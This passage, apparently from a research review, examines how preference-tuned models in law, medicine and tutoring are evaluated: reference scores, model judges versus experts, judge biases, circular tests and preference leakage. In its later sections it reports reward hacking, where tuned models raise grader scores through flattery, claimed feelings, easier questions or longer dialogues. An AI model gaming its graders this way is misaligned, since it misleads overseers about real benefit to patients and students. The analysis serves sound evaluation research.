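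Most of the ROUGE-L gain came from SFT, which alone brought the score to 0.304. GPT-4-turbo had written or revised the answers used for this step. A similar language model had also drafted the reference answers to the test's civil law questions, which legal experts then corrected. Part of the gain may therefore come from GLM4 learning how GPT-4-turbo writes. For the later rounds of DPO, Hu and colleagues dropped a training question once the model's answer cited no false statute and its BERTScore against the preferred answer was high enough. Training therefore continued on the questions where the model scored badly on the measures the researchers later used to report its improvement.

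Many of the civil questions came from people who had contacted a law firm, but none of those people judged whether an answer helped. The evidence for the tuned hotel-review replies likewise includes a gain in BERTScore.

### Benchmark accuracy and answer format

Multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions don't require comparing texts, but a program still has to find the model's answer in its output. Colombo, Pires and colleagues (2024), in *SaulLM-54B & SaulLM-141B*, had this problem with two legal models. They trained general models on more than 500 billion tokens of mostly legal text and then applied SFT and DPO. They describe DPO as alignment with human preferences in legal interpretation, although another language model picked the better answer in the legal pairs.

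Their main test was LegalBench-Instruct, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. They used balanced accuracy, which gives each possible answer equal weight, so a model can't score well by always giving the most common one. DPO raised the smaller model's average from about 66% to 73%, roughly level with GPT-4 in May 2024. It improved results on every task that involved spotting legal issues and on about 65% of the interpretation tasks, but worsened them on 62.5% of the tasks that involved reaching a legal conclusion.

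When Colombo and colleagues examined the interpretation tasks where scores had dropped, they found that the model often wrote longer answers after DPO and the scoring program failed to parse them. For example, if the program accepts only "Yes" or "No" for a question about whether a lease allows subletting, a model that answers "The tenant may sublet with the landlord's written consent" could get no credit even if it interpreted the lease correctly.

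Tuning can also raise a model's accuracy score without teaching it any law, if the original model often ignored the required format and the tuned model follows it. Researchers can check for this by reporting how many answers the scoring program couldn't read before and after tuning.

Researchers can also set the rules for reading a model's answers in advance. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) registered its scoring code beforehand, counted unreadable answers as wrong and repeated the analysis with stricter rules. Setting the rules in advance prevents anyone from choosing them after seeing the results to favor a particular model. But a model can still be marked wrong because of bad formatting rather than lack of knowledge, so the share of unreadable answers matters.

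Benchmarks are also good at exposing training that has failed. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Pre-Training is (not) What You Need in Domain Adaption*, applied DPO to a model for Taiwanese law, with the reference answer as the preferred one and the model's own answer as the rejected one. Accuracy fell on all three tasks they tested:

| Task | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
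| Bar and judicial exam, four options | 28.55% | 24.47% |
| Law journal questions, four to six options | 33.47% | 28.51% |
| Choosing the final argument in a court's legal symposium | 53.07% | 43.94% |

Guessing would give 25% on the exam questions, so after DPO the model did no better than chance. Chen and colleagues could see from this score, without a panel of lawyers, that something had gone wrong. They suggest several possible explanations, including poor training settings, too little variety in the data and the way they formed the pairs.

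### When the reference is one of several good answers

The infertility study used the same kind of pairs and had similar trouble with DPO. Liu and colleagues kept a tenth of their treatment records, about 820, for testing. GRPO narrowly beat SFT on average accuracy across three decisions: the type of infertility, the type of assisted reproduction and the drug protocol.

GRPO matched the recorded type of assisted reproduction for about 22 more patients than SFT did, but it matched the recorded drug protocol for about 11 fewer. The two models tied on the type of infertility. Overall, GRPO therefore matched about 11 more decisions out of nearly 2,500, and the researchers did not test whether this difference was statistically significant.

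DPO's average of 76.04% was only about a percentage point below GRPO's, but the average left out diagnosis, where DPO did much worse. The diagnosis was free text, so the researchers scored it separately by having a language model compare it with the record. SFT named every recorded diagnosis in 16.08% of cases, GRPO in 20.32% and DPO in only 4.63%. The share of cases with at least one correct diagnosis fell from 87.45% with SFT to 41.29% with DPO. Liu and colleagues think the two long answers in each training pair shared so much text that the model didn't learn the differences that mattered.

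Even a correct record may show only one of several reasonable plans. The researchers point out that more than one drug protocol can suit the same patient, and that the choice depends partly on the doctor. Each of the four methods matched the recorded protocol in only 59 to 64% of cases. Presumably some mismatches are mistakes and others are plans that another doctor in the same clinic might have chosen.

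In the blind comparison, specialists in reproductive medicine chose SFT's answer about half the time, roughly twice as often as GRPO's. They chose the answer based on the original physician's decision least often.

The doctors also rated the two models' answers from 1 to 5, and these ratings differed much less. SFT averaged 4.17 for reasoning against GRPO's 4.08, and 4.21 for the feasibility of the treatment plan against 4.09. Cohen's d, which is the difference divided by the standard deviation, was 0.22 for reasoning and 0.25 for feasibility, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small. The doctors saw no clear difference in diagnostic accuracy, and they found fewer invented or irrelevant statements in GRPO's answers. The ratings are consistent with SFT getting twice as many votes, because a slight advantage is enough to win a vote for the best answer, but the vote count makes the difference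 seem much larger.

The answers that doctors chose least often came from the same records that supplied the correct answers in the accuracy test and the preferred answers in DPO. If the doctors were right to reject them, a model with 100% accuracy would reproduce plans that specialists usually like less than the alternatives.

The doctors may instead have been responding to the explanations that came with the plans. The models explained their decisions step by step. The hospital's records lacked such explanations, and the researchers had used a language model to write them for the training data. The paper doesn't make clear whether the answer based on the original decision included an explanation. If it didn't, the original plan may have lost for that reason alone. The researchers could test this by showing all three plans without reasoning, or by adding reasoning of similar length and style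 to each. If the original decisions then did as well as the others, accuracy would be a fair measure of the plans, but not of what doctors value in an explanation.

Liu and colleagues asked doctors to compare SFT only with the later method that had the best automatic scores, which was GRPO, so the doctors never saw DPO's answers. This was a sensible use of their time, given how badly DPO did on diagnosis. But it means the finding about doctors' preferences applies to training on agreement with the records (GRPO), not to training on preference pairs (DPO). The study also found that the automatic scores used to choose GRPO for this comparison were a poor guide to the doctors' choices.

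### When a reference score is enough

A reference score is good evidence if the question has one correct answer, a competent person has checked the reference and the researchers claim only that the model is accurate. For example, Hu and colleagues measured the share of cited statutes whose name, number and content were all correct. To test this measure, they asked three lawyers to label 100 samples independently, and the automatic result matched the majority label 98% of the time.

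By this measure, training raised GLM4's share of correct citations from 6.5% to 38.4%. This is solid evidence that the model cites the law more accurately than before, and no client needs to confirm it. But more than 60% of its citations still contained an error, so a client shouldn't rely on them. The measure also ignores relevant statutes the model omits, so a model could improve its score by citing only the few laws it can cite accurately.

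Other fields also have questions whose answers are either right or wrong, such as the solution to an equation in tutoring or the number of days a customer has to return a pair of shoes. But a question such as how to tell a mother that she has dementia has many good answers, so similarity to any one of them is weak evidence that a response is good.

Checking a reference answer means checking whether it is right as well as whether it was copied correctly. The infertility researchers reviewed their records by hand and corrected errors, which helps to establish what each doctor decided, but not whether the doctor chose the best treatment. To establish that, several specialists would have to review the case independently, and the test could accept more than one answer where they disagreed.

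The last condition is the easiest to meet, since researchers only have to describe their result accurately. "The model answers more bar exam questions correctly" is a useful finding on its own. It doesn't by itself support a claim about clients, because good benchmark scores have failed to predict how well members of the public do with a model's help.

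## Model judges compared with experts

When a question has many good answers, researchers often use a model judge, a language model that grades or compares the outputs of other models. A judge can give credit to sound advice that shares no words with the reference answer, and it costs far less than hiring a doctor or lawyer. But its verdicts are also model outputs, so researchers need to check them against the judgment of experts in the field.

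### How a judge works

The researchers give the judge a prompt with the original question, one or two answers, and grading instructions. The instructions often include a rubric, a list of criteria such as "tells the patient when to go to the hospital". Some prompts also include a reference answer or the patient's record.

A judge can score one answer at a time, for instance from 1 to 5, or pick the better of two. Researchers usually summarize pairwise choices as a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge picks a given system's answer. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 studies, of which 42 relied mainly on scores and 7 used pairwise comparison.

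Some judges favor whichever answer comes first in a pairwise comparison. Suppose two models write equally good discharge letters and the judge picks the first letter 60% of the time. If the tuned model's letter always comes first, it wins 60% of the time. Researchers can repeat every comparison with the letters swapped, which brings the average back to 50% and shows which verdicts change with the order. Randomizing the order also removes the advantage and takes half as many judgments, but it doesn't show which verdicts depend on the order.

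### How judges became common

The 2023 paper that introduced DPO used GPT-4 as a stand-in for human evaluation, and checked its judgments by having people compare summaries of Reddit posts as well. Both compared each system's summaries with those of the same model, trained with an older reinforcement method called PPO. GPT-4 judged the summaries with two different prompts. With the first, it chose the summary that better covered the important information, but it preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. The second prompt therefore added conciseness as a criterion.

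| System | Win rate, first prompt | Win rate, second prompt | Win rate, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47% | 54% | 58% |
| SFT | 27% | 32% | 43% |
| PPO with more random sampling | 13% | 12% | 17% |

GPT-4 and the human raters ranked the systems in the same order. In the DPO comparisons, GPT-4 with the second prompt agreed with people 67% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other (65%). But with the first prompt, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries less than half the time, while people chose them more than half the time. So whether DPO appeared to beat the older method depended on the prompt's wording.

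Checking an insulin dose or a filing deadline takes training, unlike judging a summary of a Reddit post. Many researchers nevertheless use model judges without checking them against people. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, cite an analysis of text-generation research in which fewer than 8% of the studies with a model judge explicitly validated it this way. Healthcare researchers check more often, but 13 of the 49 studies that Li and colleagues reviewed involved no human experts, and the other 36 used a median of three.

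### Medicine and mental health

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of a model judge with specialists in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*. They wrote 25 prompts about diet and 25 about mental health, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo answer each one. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answers in their own fields, and GPT-4 did the same for both fields. GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time and the psychologists 72%.

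Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised both figures by four points, but with 25 prompts that is probably one changed verdict in each field. The sample is also too small to show that GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians less than they agreed with each other, because a 95% confidence interval around 64% runs from about 45% to 80%.

The explanations that GPT-4 and the experts gave for their choices show that GPT-4 often treated the more detailed answer as the clearer one, while the experts wanted short answers that a client could follow. GPT-4 also tended to overlook harmful advice. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told someone what condition they probably had based on a couple of nonspecific symptoms.

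GPT-4 is now several generations old, but later studies also found that agreement varies greatly with the task. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study in which Williams and colleagues compared five model judges with clinicians. Even the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), another review, reports that model judges of clinical summaries sometimes followed expert ratings less closely than BERTScore did.

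Model judges seem especially poor at detecting omissions. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three judges on 540 answers to medical questions, for which clinicians had recorded what each answer left out. It measured how well the judges separated complete from incomplete answers using AUC, the probability that a judge scores a random complete answer above a random incomplete one. The AUCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. With one rubric, GPT-5 Mini flagged 93% of the incomplete answers, but it flagged about nine in ten answers overall. On a second dataset the best AUC was 0.66, though GPT-4.1 had labelled those answers using criteria that clinicians wrote.

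Agreement is much higher when the rubric specifies exactly what to look for. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini agreed with trained annotators on 95.4% of 3,864 narrow rubric items. The studies Li and colleagues reviewed fit this pattern. Agreement was 0.82 to 0.93 on structured documentation and 0.47 to 0.71 on complex reasoning, although these ranges combine different statistics.

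A model judge's average agreement with experts can hide wide variation between the qualities being judged. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three communication experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support, using 21 dimensions from four rating schemes. The median weighted kappa between Gemini and the experts was 0.60, but values ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across dimensions.

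The highest and lowest values come from the same rating scheme. Gemini did best at judging whether the supporter encouraged the other person to elaborate, which a rater can often tell from the questions in the text. It did worst at judging whether the supporter dismissed the person's emotions, where the experts' agreement with each other was 0.35 to 0.51. A clinic that relied on the median of 0.60 would be too confident in Gemini's ability to detect whether its chatbot dismisses frightened patients' emotions.

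### Law and education

In law, too, model judges do well on questions with an official answer. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model judge agreed with human raters on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes. In nearly all the disagreements, the judge rejected an answer that the raters accepted, often because it was correct but not specific enough. The raters were two of the paper's authors, who had the official answers and the relevant legal documents. The study therefore shows that a model judge can check an answer against a source, but it doesn't compare the judge with lawyers.

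*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) used nine people who had passed China's national legal qualification exam as experts. Three of them rated each of three outcomes in 50 simulated mediations. The experts' agreement with each other, measured by average kappa, was 0.613 on the risk of a lawsuit, 0.529 on whether the parties reached consensus and only 0.344 on whether the parties were satisfied. On satisfaction, the model judges' agreement with the experts' majority vote was similarly low, at 0.229 to 0.358. Researchers studying real mediations could ask the parties whether they were satisfied.

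*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested three recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, as judges of reasoning about human rights cases. The models agreed with the human consensus 96 to 98% of the time on whether an answer contained a given step of legal reasoning. Their rank correlation with the humans was only 0.16 to 0.33 on how comprehensively an answer carried out the steps. The three human annotators gave most answers similar grades, which left little variation for the models to match, so the low correlation doesn't necessarily mean that the models graded badly.

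Some legal papers report how well model judges agree with each other instead of with experts. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), on tasks for magistrates, four model judges ranked the tested models almost identically, with a concordance of 0.984 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings, so the ranking is unlikely to depend on which of the four a researcher uses. But models trained on similar data could all prefer a style of judgment that magistrates dislike.

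Lawyers also agree more when the task is more specific. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) split each legal answer into separate points for reviewers to grade, which raised agreement between legal experts on correctness by 11%.

For education, *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) compared a model judge's ratings with those of people with math tutoring experience. The rank correlation was 0.71 for overall quality, 0.79 for how caring a reply was and 0.54 for how useful it was, so the judge was a better guide to a reply's tone than to whether it would help a student with the problem. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), educators compared human and model tutoring without knowing which was which, and the model's assessments of good tutoring did not fully match theirs.

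### Length and self-preference

Swapping the order of the answers controls for position bias, but model judges can also favor longer answers or answers from related models. Healthcare studies rarely test for these biases. Of the 49 studies in Li and colleagues' review, three tested for position bias, two for self-preference and one for length bias.

In the early DPO experiments, adding concision to GPT-4's judging instructions raised DPO's win rate by seven points and brought it closer to the human result, which gives a rough idea of how much length affects a model judge. Preference tuning can make a model write more, as it did with the legal model that Colombo and colleagues tested. A judge that favors long answers could then rate the tuned model higher even if a client would only have more to read.

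*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) measured self-preference among model judges. Afrasyab deleted half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations, so that a careful answer would ask for the missing details or at least express uncertainty. Four models from different companies answered, and the same four then judged all 200 answers. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency, judges favored answers from their own company's model, by about 10 percentage points in the case of GPT-5.5. Leaving out each company's own judge when scoring its model changed which model appeared safest.

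The evidence for this effect is limited, since the study has only four models and a p-value of 0.04. But shared errors are also a plausible cause, in addition to favoritism. If a model has wrongly learned that two drugs are safe together, a judge from the same family may have learned the same error and approve the answer. The same could happen if the judge is related to the model that wrote the training data.

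### How much the judge's design matters

Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared ten recent judge models, three levels of detail in the prompt and four rating scales. In one task, the judges rated how toxic or how positive a sentence was, and the researchers compared the results with human ratings. On a scale from 1 to 7, the judges' averages differed from the human averages by 0.11 points on average. But changing the rating scale alone could move a judge's average toxicity rating by up to 0.93 points. Most of this shift came from a scale of −3 to 3, perhaps because judges treated zero as "neutral" and not just as the midpoint.

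In the other task, the judges checked answers to 600 difficult questions against the right answers. They were 96.5% accurate on average. This figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers counted a verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of the judge designs agreed on it.

Equally accurate judges made different kinds of errors. Accepting wrong answers accounted for 81% of errors with the shortest prompt, but only 52% with the longest. A judge with 96.5% accuracy makes 21 errors in 600 judgments. With the short prompt, it would accept about 17 wrong answers and reject four right ones, while with the long prompt it would accept 11 and reject 10. The judge with the long prompt is safer for medical advice because it accepts fewer wrong answers.

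The choice of model mattered most. On the 47 most ambiguous answers, two judges that differed only in the underlying model disagreed 36.5% of the time. No model was consistently best. One ranked first with some combinations of prompt and scale and ninth with others. Averaging the ratings of three different models reduced the deviation from human ratings by more than a third. The tasks were general, so the results don't show how well any of the judges would rate legal advice or a treatment plan.

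### When the experts disagree

Researchers often combine several people's grades into one label, such as the median, and then measure how closely a model judge agrees with it. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can make a judge appear to match or surpass people when it doesn't.

Suppose six nurses rate the kindness of a letter to a patient as 1, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5. On average, two nurses' ratings differ by 1.7 points. A judge that gives every letter a 3 differs from the median by zero. Comparing these two figures exaggerates the judge's advantage, because the judge is measured against the median, which smooths out individual differences, while the nurses are measured against each other. If we compare each nurse with the median of the other five, the average difference falls to 1.0.

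The judge still does better than the nurses on this letter, but only because the nurses disagree about it. If all six had given it a 5, the same judge would be off by two points. Choosing items that people dispute therefore also favors the judge.

In a software engineering study, He and colleagues found both effects. In one dataset, six people rated how well 400 short messages explained the reasons for changes to a program. On the half with the most disagreement, agreement measured by Krippendorff's alpha was 0.63 between GPT-4 and the pooled label, but only 0.40 among the raters. When the researchers instead compared each rater with the median of the other five, the raters' agreement rose to 0.57, and the difference from GPT-4 was not statistically significant. Across all 400 messages, people did slightly better than GPT-4, at 0.78 against 0.75.

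For another dataset, the researchers treated one human rater as the judge and selected the code summaries on which the other two raters disagreed. This person appeared to beat the other raters by 0.48 for one programming language and 0.39 for another. GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same summaries was smaller, at 0.26 and 0.30. Newer judges (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) were not consistently better than the older ones.

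The empathy and mediation studies make the same uneven comparison. Kumar and colleagues measured Gemini's agreement with the median of the three experts, but measured the experts' agreement with each other in pairs. Gemini's median kappa of 0.60, against the experts' 0.58, therefore doesn't establish that it did as well as a typical expert. The mediation study likewise compared its judges with a majority vote and its experts with each other in pairs, so the judges may be further behind the experts than the reported figures indicate.

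### The case for judges

Even so, model judges are cheap enough to grade every answer instead of a small sample, and they may apply a rubric more consistently than a group of busy clinicians. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a panel of judges came within one point of clinicians' helpfulness scores 80% of the time, while clinicians came within one point of each other 63% of the time. Pooling scores may explain part of this difference, but it probably doesn't fully explain why judges do better than untrained people. In the empathy study, Gemini agreed with the experts more closely than paid online workers did on 18 of the 21 dimensions.

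The case is weaker if the judge and the experts agree for different reasons. DeLucia and colleagues found that when a judge and a clinician both marked an answer as incomplete, their reasons fully matched in only 24.6% of cases. For one answer about pregnancy, the clinician marked a warning against weights that could drop on the abdomen as missing, while the judge marked a warning about conditions such as preeclampsia as missing. Developers could revise the answer until the judge marked it complete and still leave out the clinician's warning. Kim (2026) points out in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* that high agreement doesn't establish that judges and people are rating the same thing. She proposes using judge scores to supplement human ratings, not replace them.

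### Rare and dangerous answers

Average agreement is also a poor measure of whether a judge catches rare dangers. If 10 of 1,000 answers are dangerous, a judge that approves everything agrees with a perfect expert 99% of the time. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two physicians and a panel of three model judges assessed 95 simulated emergency consultations. The panel's kappa was 0.96 with the first physician and 0.94 with the second on whether the model playing the doctor gave in to the patient. But the first physician labeled 5 of the conversations as avoidance and the second labeled 10, while the panel labeled none. One of its judges used the label for 7 conversations, but the other two outvoted it every time.

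In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) made 416 copies of correct records of AI agents working with patient files, planting one error in each copy, such as a tenfold overdose or a missing blood test. Six open models judged the originals and the copies separately.

When the judges saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct cases. If an error had left the answer unchanged, the judges could not tell the faulty copy from the original and flagged it no more often. A researcher who tested only the faulty copies would still have credited the judges with catching more than half of the errors. When the judges could also see the agent's actions and the data it had retrieved, they flagged 7% of the correct cases and distinguished most faulty copies from the originals.

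With that information, the judges missed about 3% of the most dangerous errors. There were only 12 such errors, and Ghafouri assigned their severity by rule, without review by clinicians. MedGemma, the one judge with medical training, was the only one to miss overdoses. In DeLucia and colleagues' study, a judge with medical training also did no better than a general model. Researchers therefore can't assume a medical model will be the safer judge.

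Model judges can also be too strict. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), physicians found about 8 of 120 answers unsafe. The judge flagged all of them, but it flagged 44% of the answers in total, so a physician would have to read more than six flagged answers, on average, to find an unsafe one. Eight cases are also too few to show that the judge rarely misses unsafe answers, because a judge that misses a quarter of them would still catch all eight about 10% of the time.

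Afrasyab found the opposite tendency. His four model judges approved 66 to 84% of a sample of 50 answers, while the two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%. Whether the judges were too lenient therefore depends partly on which clinician is right.

A detailed rubric can make a judge more consistent, but it covers only the dangers its writers foresaw. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) notes that HealthBench deducts points for unsafe advice only if clinicians listed that advice for the particular question. Even a judge that applied the rubric perfectly would deduct nothing for dangerous advice they had not listed.

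## Simulated recipients and tests that reuse the training signal

A model can play the recipient, such as a student who makes mistakes or a patient who doesn't want to stop smoking, just as a model judge can stand in for an expert. Simulated recipients cost little to run and can't be harmed, so researchers use them both to train models and to test them. The test results are hard to interpret when the same simulator or judge was also used in training.

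### How a test becomes circular

In a circular test, researchers use the same scorer to train a model and to evaluate it. They use a simulated recipient, a model judge or a formula to select the better answer in each training pair, and preference tuning makes the model produce more answers like those selected. They then grade the tuned model with the same scorer and report the higher grade as evidence that the model now serves recipients better.

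The higher grade shows that the optimization succeeded, which is worth knowing because training can fail, but it doesn't show whether recipients benefit. Suppose a scorer's rating of a tutor's reply is the sum of two independent parts: how much the reply helps the student, and how much it contains something else the scorer favors, such as praise. Each part follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. If researchers always pick the highest-rated of four replies, the picked replies score about 1.46 points above average, but only 0.73 of those points come from helpfulness. If the scorer responds to praise alone, the picked replies still score 1.03 points above average but help students no more than the others do.

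A model trained on these picks can learn to praise students as well as to help them, and it will also do so on new questions. Researchers can rule out memorized answers by testing on held-out questions, but the scorer favors praise on those questions too. To find out how much of the gain is real, they need a measurement that doesn't depend on the scorer.

### A tutor trained to get correct replies

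Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, wanted a math tutor whose replies lead students to correct answers. They built and tested it in these steps:

1. At each point in a tutoring dialogue, they collected four possible tutor replies: one from the human tutor, one from GPT-4o and two from smaller Llama models.
2. A student model called LLMKT estimated the probability that the student would answer correctly in the next turn.
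3. GPT-4o graded each reply with a rubric that covered accuracy, hints, encouragement and whether the tutor withheld the final answer.
4. The researchers averaged the two scores, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A reply with a predicted probability of 0.8 and a rubric score of 0.9 received 0.85. Two replies formed a preference pair if their averages differed by more than 0.1, which produced 9,662 training pairs.
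5. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate GPT-4o's replies and then applied DPO.
6. LLMKT and GPT-4o graded the tuned model's replies at 3,101 points in new dialogues.

The tuned model, an open model with 8 billion parameters, was tested on the same two signals used to train it. The average predicted probability of a correct answer was 0.65 for the tuned model, 0.49 for the much larger GPT-4o and 0.45 for the human tutors. On the rubric, the two models scored about the same, with 9.37 out of 10 for the tuned model and 9.40 for GPT-4o.

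How far this result applies to students depends first on how accurate LLMKT is. Its AUC for telling correct answers from incorrect ones was 0.76, where 0.5 is chance. But the dialogues came from MathDial, in which crowd workers played the tutors and GPT-3.5 played the students, so the AUC measures how well LLMKT predicts GPT-3.5's answers to human tutors. The tuned model's replies differed from the human tutors' because training had selected them for high LLMKT predictions, and nobody checked whether LLMKT was equally accurate on them.

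One of the paper's examples shows what the tuned model learned. Chloe buys strawberries at \$50 a dozen and sells them at \$30 per half dozen, and a student has forgotten to subtract her costs. The human tutor points this out and tells the student to try again, and LLMKT predicts a 33% chance that the student will succeed. The predicted chance is 59% with GPT-4o's reply, which works out the profit on half a dozen and asks for the total, and 84% with the tuned model's reply, which asks what \$50 divided by 2 is.

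Breaking a problem into steps can be good teaching, and Scarlatos and colleagues report that the model's questions usually required more than simple arithmetic. But a student can divide 50 by 2 without understanding why costs matter. A tutor that asks easier questions will get more correct answers whether or not its students learn more. The rubric was supposed to discourage oversimplification, but GPT-4o's reply and the tuned model's both received full marks. Testing students on a similar problem the next day, without the tutor, would show which model had taught them more.

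The researchers also asked two volunteer university students to rate 50 turns from 10 dialogues without knowing who had written each reply. The volunteers ranked three replies by how likely each was to get a correct answer, with 1 as the best rank. The tuned model averaged a rank of 1.75, against 2.12 for the human tutors and 2.13 for GPT-4o. It also received the highest rubric score, 8.55 against GPT-4o's 8.07. These differences were statistically significant.

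However, the two volunteers barely agreed. Kendall's tau between their rankings was 0.06, which means that, ignoring ties, they put a pair of replies in the same order about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Their rubric scores had a correlation of 0.15, so one volunteer's scores explained only about 2% of the variation in the other's. Both could still slightly favor the tuned model on average while preferring it on different turns. But two raters and ten dialogues provide only weak evidence of how other adults would judge the replies, and neither rater was a child learning math.

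Scarlatos and colleagues say early on that their most significant limitation is that "we do not experiment with real students". They released their code so that others with access to students could run such experiments.

### One model as patient and grader

In *Preference Tree Optimization*, Baruch, Butman and colleagues (2026) used an even more circular design. They trained Llama 2 7B as a counselor in motivational interviewing, in which the counselor helps clients find their own reasons for change. GPT-3.5 both played the patients, who smoked or were obese, and graded the conversations.

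At each turn, the counselor wrote several possible replies. In one version of the method, the researchers simulated five more turns after each reply before GPT-3.5 graded the result. The highest- and lowest-graded replies became a preference pair if their grades differed by enough. After each of seven rounds of training, the counselor talked with 96 virtual patients, and GPT-3.5 filled in the same questionnaires it had used to build the pairs. The average score rose from 3.45 for the original model to 3.98.

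The questionnaires are meant for clients and cover how satisfied the client was, whether the client learned anything and whether the therapist "made me feel like it cared about me". GPT-3.5 could only estimate whether a client might say so. Some items also reward behavior that a client might not want from a machine, such as sharing its feelings or saying when it is happy or sad, so a counselor could gain points for claiming to be sad about a patient's weight.

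Baruch and colleagues discuss this kind of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the job better. They argue that any automated grader can be exploited, so using GPT-3.5 for both roles is not the main risk. They also note that the grader's scores correlated moderately with human assessments.

Using GPT-3.5 as both patient and grader adds to the risk, though using a second model wouldn't remove it. If GPT-3.5's simulated patients respond too readily to flattery, GPT-3.5 as a grader may also score flattery as good counseling. A different grader might not make the same error. The grades' correlation with human assessments may also weaken after a model has been trained for seven rounds to raise those grades. The study doesn't show whether real smokers would smoke less, or even whether they would like the new counselor better.

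### When other graders disagree

Some later projects added graders that had not supplied the training signal. *PEARL*, from May 2026, describes a math tutor of the same name, which its developers trained with simulated students and their own reward model. The reward model grades eight aspects of a dialogue, including accuracy, guidance and emotional support. The developers also had an outside model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, grade the tutor, and asked experienced teachers to compare whole dialogues without knowing which tutor had produced each one.

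| Tutor | Score from own reward model | Score from outside judge | Teachers' preference for PEARL over this tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEARL | 92.9 | 84.2 | – |
| Its base model | 79.6 | 69.1 | 66.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 91.8 | 85.7 | 42.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 93.9 | 90.4 | 41.2% |

All three graders scored PEARL well above its base model, so that gain isn't specific to the reward model. But only the reward model scored PEARL above GPT-5.1, and the teachers preferred GPT-5.1. A paper that reported only the reward model's scores could have claimed to beat a leading proprietary model.

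The developers also tested PEARL with two simulated students from other projects, and it beat its base model by 11 to 15 points with each of the three simulators. This suggests that PEARL hadn't merely learned to exploit one simulator. But the scores with its own simulator are identical to those from its own reward model, so that reward model apparently also graded the tests with the other two simulators.

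Training also showed that a reward can produce behavior students may not want. One stage raised the reward model's score from 81.5 to 88.6, but the average dialogue grew from 6.8 to 16.7 rounds. The developers added a penalty for extra turns, which brought the average back to 6.9 rounds without lowering the overall score. They could find this problem by counting turns, but a tutor that bores students or makes them feel stupid would be harder to detect with a simulator.

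In *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026), Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar used GPT-5 both to write the preferred replies and to grade the results. The tutor had to respond to errors in math solutions, which language models had also written. For each preferred reply, GPT-4.1 wrote a worse version, for example by adding a factual error or giving away the answer.

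The researchers also used a second grader, a small model built to assess tutoring, and the two graders often disagreed. For "actionability", or whether a reply gives the student something to do next, GPT-5 gave full marks to 76% of its own factually correct replies, while the small model gave full marks to 20%. The researchers read the replies and found that GPT-5 often revealed the whole solution, which left the student little to do.

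Ten people, most or all of whom worked or studied in universities, then compared replies in 35 dialogues. They chose the tuned model over GPT-5 in 54.3% of cases, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 38% to 70%, so this doesn't establish that either tutor was better. They chose the DPO version over the SFT version in only 35.3% of cases, though the SFT version didn't necessarily win the rest, because raters could also call two replies equally good or equally poor. GPT-5 had rated 60% of replies factually correct after SFT and 70% after DPO and the addition of more training pairs, but people did not show a correspondingly clear preference for the DPO version.

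Petukhova and colleagues say that they measured the quality of responses, and that measuring learning would require a controlled study with real students.

### Preference leakage

Using a different model as the judge doesn't always make a test independent. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies judges that are related to the model that generated the training data in one of three ways: the two are the same model, one was made by further training the other, or both belong to the same family. The tuned model may then learn a style or format from the training data that the judge favors for reasons unrelated to quality.

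To measure this, the researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained three copies of a small model, one on each set of answers, and had the large models judge the copies against each other. For a comparison between two copies, let $w_r$ be a copy's win rate with the judge that wrote its training data, and $w_o$ its win rate with the judge that wrote the other copy's data. The leakage score for that copy is

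$$\frac{w_r - m}{m}, \qquad m = \frac{w_r + w_o}{2}$$

and the researchers average it over the two copies. If each copy wins 60% of the time with its related judge and 40% with the other, $m$ is 0.5 and the score is 20%.

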